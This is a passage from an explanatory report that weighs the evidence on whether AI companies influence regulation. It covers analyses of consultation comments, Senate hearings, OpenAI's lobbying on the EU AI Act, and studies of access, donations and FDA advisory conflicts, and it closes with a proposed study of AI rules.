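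The numbers in the table count opinions about influence. Agenda setting came up in 15 interviews, but this does not show that companies use it more often than donations or that it works better. The interviewees had also just seen it on a list, which may have prompted them to mention it. Experts at think tanks compete with companies for officials' attention, which may make company influence look larger to them. The sample did not include company lobbyists, who would know more about what happens in private meetings. The results are most useful as a guide to what researchers should look for. They also date from a time when the United States had no general AI law for companies to weaken.

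### Counting what companies put in writing

Public documents avoid some of these problems because other researchers can check the count. Birhane and colleagues sorted the tactics in 100 news articles into 27 types and found 249 instances. The most common categories were shaping public debate, and breaking or contesting laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. The companies' most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The articles centred on large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Reporters are especially likely to see executives with ministers at such events. The count also includes breaking copyright law, which does not necessarily influence policy. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

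Formal consultations give a more complete record, since American agencies normally publish the comments they receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) studied 40 federal consultations on AI by 10 agencies to see whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly excluding those shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

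Companies cited less evidence than any group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as companies did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of companies. Just over half of the 779 commenters cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies.

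Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. They also criticise companies that demand evidence-based policy for offering so little evidence. But a company that can phone an official may put less effort into its public comment, so the conclusion about capture is compatible with a great deal of private influence. The study did not measure what effect the comments had. It discusses Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

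The number of comments from each group is also a poor guide to capture. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes an Australian consultation in which individuals sent 161 submissions, companies 106 and nonprofits 65. These counts reflect who heard about the consultation and had time to write.

The largest AI consultation, on what should go into Trump's AI Action Plan, drew 10,068 responses in early 2025. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and had a language model give every response up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, two models agreed on about 85% of these labels, so the totals are approximate. After the researchers removed 485 responses as vague or off-topic, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capitalists, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last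 group included individuals, banks and the technology industry's trade associations, so it is a poor measure of opinion outside business.

The close reading is more informative. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, which fits the distraction charge, but most also said little about catastrophe. Anthropic was the main exception, and asked for mandatory testing of models that might threaten national security. These comments therefore don't show most of the industry exaggerating danger in 2025.

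Carvão and his co-authors finished their paper before the plan came out in July 2025, so they could not test whether anyone's comment had influenced it. Under the plan, agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. This goes some way towards what Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted but falls well short of overriding state law. The plan does not bind agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* points out, but three executive orders released alongside it do. One speeds up permits for data centres, and Amazon had asked for fewer permitting barriers in its comment. But in January, before the consultation opened, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so companies may simply have asked for what they expected him to approve.

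Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony and 21 witnesses. She grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that both company witnesses and senators expressed: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies developing it serve national values.

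Leach's best example of influence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. In this case the dates are consistent with her argument, although Blumenthal could have heard the same hope almost anywhere.

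They fit less well elsewhere. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons also connected AI with democratic values at the first hearing, before two of the four company witnesses Leach quotes on that theme had testified. The senators and executives may have drawn on ideas that were already common in Washington. Leach writes that ten of 16 participants came from the technology industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them purely as industry. Several others had mixed or former ties.

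She also argues that the hearings neglected present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage, but she attributes this mainly to promises of future benefits. This complicates the charge that fear of AI distracts from present harms, because optimism could distract from them just as effectively.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety work to avoid regulation. A company can adopt a technique that takes its product outside an existing law, such as training on synthetic data so that privacy rules may no longer apply. It can also publish tests and safety methods that persuade regulators to rely on standards the industry controls. The paper explains how this could happen and gives examples, but it does not estimate how often it does. The same safety test can protect the public and help a company argue against a law, so showing that a company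 benefits from a test does not show that the test is a pretence.

### OpenAI's paper and the AI Act

OpenAI's dealings with the European Union in 2022 allow a closer comparison, because a private document later became public. OpenAI staff met European Commission officials that June to discuss the draft AI Act. In September the company sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments. Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. OpenAI said EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

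The paper mainly discussed which systems the Act would class as "high-risk", a label that brings duties such as risk management, detailed records and human oversight. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI wanted these duties to depend on how the model was used.

| What OpenAI wanted in 2022 | What the final Act contains | Match |
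|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | No default high-risk label, but separate duties for developers of general-purpose models | Partial |
| Realistic AI-generated text and images should not count as high-risk, because labelling was enough | No high-risk label for such content as a class, and a duty to mark or disclose much of it | Close |
| Drafting job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision | Close |
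| Companies should be able to make safety updates quickly, without a long new assessment | No special exemption for safety updates | None |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, looked at the version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 and told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". The table partly supports both remarks. But the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. OpenAI had not asked for these duties in its 2022 paper, although it told TIME in 2023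 that it supported a separate category for such models.

The earlier drafts make OpenAI's influence harder to establish. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not deal with general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed that such systems should not automatically fall under the Act. France, the next chair, proposed in May 2022 that general-purpose systems should instead meet many of the high-risk duties if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. In its paper, OpenAI therefore argued for something close to what Slovenia had proposed ten months earlier.

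The exemption for minor tasks has a similar history. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, was already working on a way to exclude systems with little effect on decisions. It circulated a more detailed version in September, the same month as OpenAI's paper. OpenAI may have encouraged the Czech officials, but they already had the idea.

In February 2023, five months after OpenAI's paper made its argument about realistic text, the two members leading the work in Parliament still proposed putting systems that generate complex text without human oversight on the high-risk list. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities, and the proposal was gone by June. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but its paper may not have been the cause, since those members also opposed the proposal and had votes. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied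 to place the main duties on whoever puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

A law can therefore match a company's request for at least three reasons. The company may have persuaded the officials. Both may have taken the idea from the same place, such as an earlier draft or a common legal principle. Or one may have anticipated the other. For example, a company may ask for a change it knows is coming, or officials may drop a clause because they expect companies to fight it. Dated drafts can weaken some of these explanations, as the Czech text does here, but they seldom rule out all but one.

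OpenAI may have influenced the Act even though it did not get its exemption for safety updates, because the Act might have been stricter in other ways without the company's lobbying. Industry pressure also continued after OpenAI's paper. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two mentioned Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for looser rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. The final Act kept binding duties, so this campaign achieved less than its supporters wanted.

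When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI's paper asking European officials for lighter duties was still private. The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, because he was speaking about future models and the paper mostly concerned existing ones. But either one alone would have given a misleading picture of whether OpenAI wanted more regulation or less. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

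The paper became known because TIME obtained it, and the June meeting because the Commission had kept a record. The final negotiations over the Act took place in private in December 2023. If a company changed a negotiator's mind by phone during those talks, comparing the drafts would show only that the text had changed.

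## What experiments and statistics show about access and financial ties

Researchers can estimate what officials would have done without a company's influence by comparing many similar decisions made with and without a private contact or financial tie. They have done this for members of Congress, White House visitors, drug committees and federal rules. The comparison is most reliable when the contact or apparent tie is assigned at random, as it was in only one of these studies.

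### Donors who asked for a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked for meetings with 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from the same party, about a bill to ban a chemical. None of them had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

Kalla and Broockman turned these requests into an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They sorted the offices into 64 small groups with similar politics and randomly picked one office in each. CREDO told the chosen offices by email that the visitors were "active political donors", and sent the other offices the same email with the words "concerned constituents" instead.

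| Who met the visitors | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, but it made senior people much more likely to attend. The evidence for this is stronger for senior aides than for members of Congress. Only eight members came in person, five of them to meet declared donors, and that five-to-three split could be due to chance.

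The emails did not state that the visitors had donated to the member in question, though staff may have assumed it. An office might have hoped for a future donation, or thought that donors knew or cared more about the subject. The experiment could not separate these motives. It also provides little evidence about famous company heads, who can probably see a senior official without anyone mentioning donations.

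Kalla and Broockman's experiment also does not show that access changes policy. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two sets of offices, and several of them had never answered CREDO's request. With so few cosponsors, Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the meetings had any effect.

### Executives at the White House

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of large listed companies from 2009 to 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares gained on average 0.38% more than they would otherwise have been expected to. The extra gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's presidential campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the others.

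A company may send its chief executive to Washington when it already has good news coming, so its share price could have risen without the meeting. Two comparisons make that less likely. Share prices also rose when the government released the logs, especially if the press had not already reported the visit. And Donald Trump's victory in 2016 unexpectedly made access to Obama's officials much less valuable. Over the next three days, shares of companies with that access did about 0.70% worse than those of similar companies without it, even after Brown and Huang allowed for donations, lobbying and government contracts. But some of the companies with access may have expected to lose from Trump's policies for other reasons.

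Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about politics. Brown and Huang therefore also matched the visiting executives' companies with similar companies whose executives had not visited. After the meetings, the visitors' companies' government contracts grew relative to those of the matched companies, and regulators seemed to treat the visitors' companies more favourably. This is closer to evidence of influence, but companies preparing to bid for contracts have reason to ask for meetings, so the contracts might explain some of the visits.

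Nobody could repeat the study properly for Trump's first term because he closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017, as Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price* points out. The method also requires a share price, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their heads went to the White House in May 2023.

### Votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. Members declare their financial ties and vote individually, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted after hearing the same evidence.

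In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without such ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

Lurie and colleagues (2006) describe that case in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, but they found a much weaker pattern in general. They examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, of which 76 had a suitable vote on a specific drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. Members with any tie to an affected company were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

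Oddly, this tendency appeared among members with ties to the manufacturer's competitors but not among those with ties to the manufacturer. Only 11 meetings allowed a test of ties to the manufacturer, too few to detect a modest bias. Lurie and colleagues also suggest that any tie may signal a friendlier attitude towards the industry.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the drug's sponsor, usually its manufacturer, from those who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors. Her odds ratios compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members without ties. The third column converts these ratios into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the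 sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

For members with ties to both sides, the effect was not statistically significant. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties may depend less on any one company. A member paid by two rivals also has something to lose whichever way the vote goes. Alternatively, experts whom several companies want to hire may already be more knowledgeable or sceptical, in which case the extra ties did not make them impartial. She also worried that a biased adviser might collect more ties to look like one of these experts.

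The evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes is stronger than the evidence that they matter more than multiple ties. A rough calculation from Pham-Kanter's figures, treating the two estimates as independent, suggests that a gap as wide as the one between 1.16 and 1.49 would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Banning advisers with financial ties may also have drawbacks. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that after Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts from FDA advisory committees, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. They also found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one.

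*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence linking financial ties to members' votes. The link was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The money may not have changed their minds, since companies can pay for people who already support a drug to attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. Someone convening an expert group can similarly get agreeable advice by picking members who already share their views.

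### Comments and meetings on federal rules

American agencies normally invite written comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. This may be because companies send agencies better information. That explanation would be weaker for AI, since Tran and colleagues found that companies cited less evidence than most other commenters in AI consultations.

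Public attention may limit this influence. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Congress pays a great deal of attention to AI, though probably less to a technical definition than to a new regulator.

Private contact can begin before there is a proposal to comment on. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) surveyed people who had responded to early notices about 19 possible transport rules. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 said they had also talked privately with officials. These contacts were associated with agencies moving in the direction the person wanted, even after accounting for other kinds of lobbying. Yackee also found tentative evidence that they helped to get unwanted rules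 withdrawn. This is rare statistical support for the idea that private talks keep subjects off the agenda.

One of Yackee's two measures of private contact was the participants' own rating of how much difference it made. Her team interviewed them after the agencies had issued or abandoned the rules, so people who got what they wanted may have overestimated the effect of their conversations.

*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) avoided that problem by comparing texts. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules just before agencies issue them, and since 1993 it has had to log its meetings with outsiders. Haeder and Yackee identified 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. Outsiders had lobbied the office on only 126 of them. For those rules, they used software to measure how much the text had changed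 between the agency's draft and the published version.

*OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) reports that more lobbying was associated with more changes to rules, and that rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups had lobbied. It reports no similarly strong effect for public interest groups, but those groups had lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. In one example, an organisation asked for a delay before a rule applied to a common asthma drug, and the final version allowed an extra year.

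By this stage the agency had already responded to public comments, and the White House had usually had earlier chances to ask for changes. That makes the meetings a more plausible cause of the changes to the text. But the software measured how much the text had changed, not whether it had moved towards what the lobbyists wanted. The results therefore cannot establish that the office is fundamentally deregulatory, although the Center for Progressive Reform, which wants stronger regulation, cites them as further evidence of this in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

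### How far the results apply to AI

None of these studies measured AI policy. The experiment on donors is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns who attends a meeting. The studies of rules are closer to policy, although the groups chose which rules to lobby on. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI companies' access influences policy, but they don't show how much.

The results on drug committees are harder to apply to AI advisers. Drug committees have held hundreds of yes-or-no votes, each on one company's product. AI advisers more often agree on a joint text, so there may be no individual votes to compare. Rival drug companies can also want opposite results from the same vote, whereas AI companies may all benefit from a weak testing rule. An adviser with ties to five AI companies could then be as biased as one with ties to a single company, which is consistent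 with Krishna and Morgan's model.

Major AI decisions are also too few for this kind of analysis. If governments adopted 50% of the proposals that companies raised privately and 30% of similar proposals raised only in public, researchers would need about 90 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has produced only a handful of major orders and agreements on AI since 2023.

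### A study of AI rules

Researchers could get enough cases by adapting Haeder and Yackee's method to follow individual requests instead of whole rules. They would begin with every rule on AI or advanced chips that the Office of Management and Budget had reviewed over several years, including rules that agencies later withdrew. Starting from a complete list would stop them from studying only the meetings that participants boast about. For each rule they would need:

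- the draft that the agency sent for review, and the published rule or withdrawal notice
- the log of meetings, with dates, names and any documents that the visitors handed over
- the written comments that the same organisations had already submitted
- any dated drafts from the weeks in between, which agencies might refuse to release as internal deliberations

Two people would judge whether the final text had moved towards each request, without knowing which organisation had made it or whether it had come up at a meeting. The researchers would then compare requests a company raised at a meeting with those it made only in writing about the same rule, which would hold constant the politics of the rule and the company's general standing. Repeating the comparison for campaign groups would show whether meetings help everyone or mainly business. Requests about the same rule are likely to succeed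 or fail together, so the researchers would probably need more than 90 of each kind.

The office meets anyone who asks about a rule under review, according to Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*, so officials' preferences should not decide who gets a meeting. But companies would probably use meetings for the requests they cared about most or expected to win, which would make the meetings look more effective than they were. Dated drafts of the rule would help by showing which changes officials had already made before a meeting.

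The study would miss telephone calls to the president, as well as executive orders and voluntary commitments, which do not go through this process. A similar study in Brussels could use the European Commission's published minutes. Any official with more meeting requests than free hours could allocate meetings by lottery. Researchers could then compare what happened to proposals from organisations that won a meeting and from those that did not.
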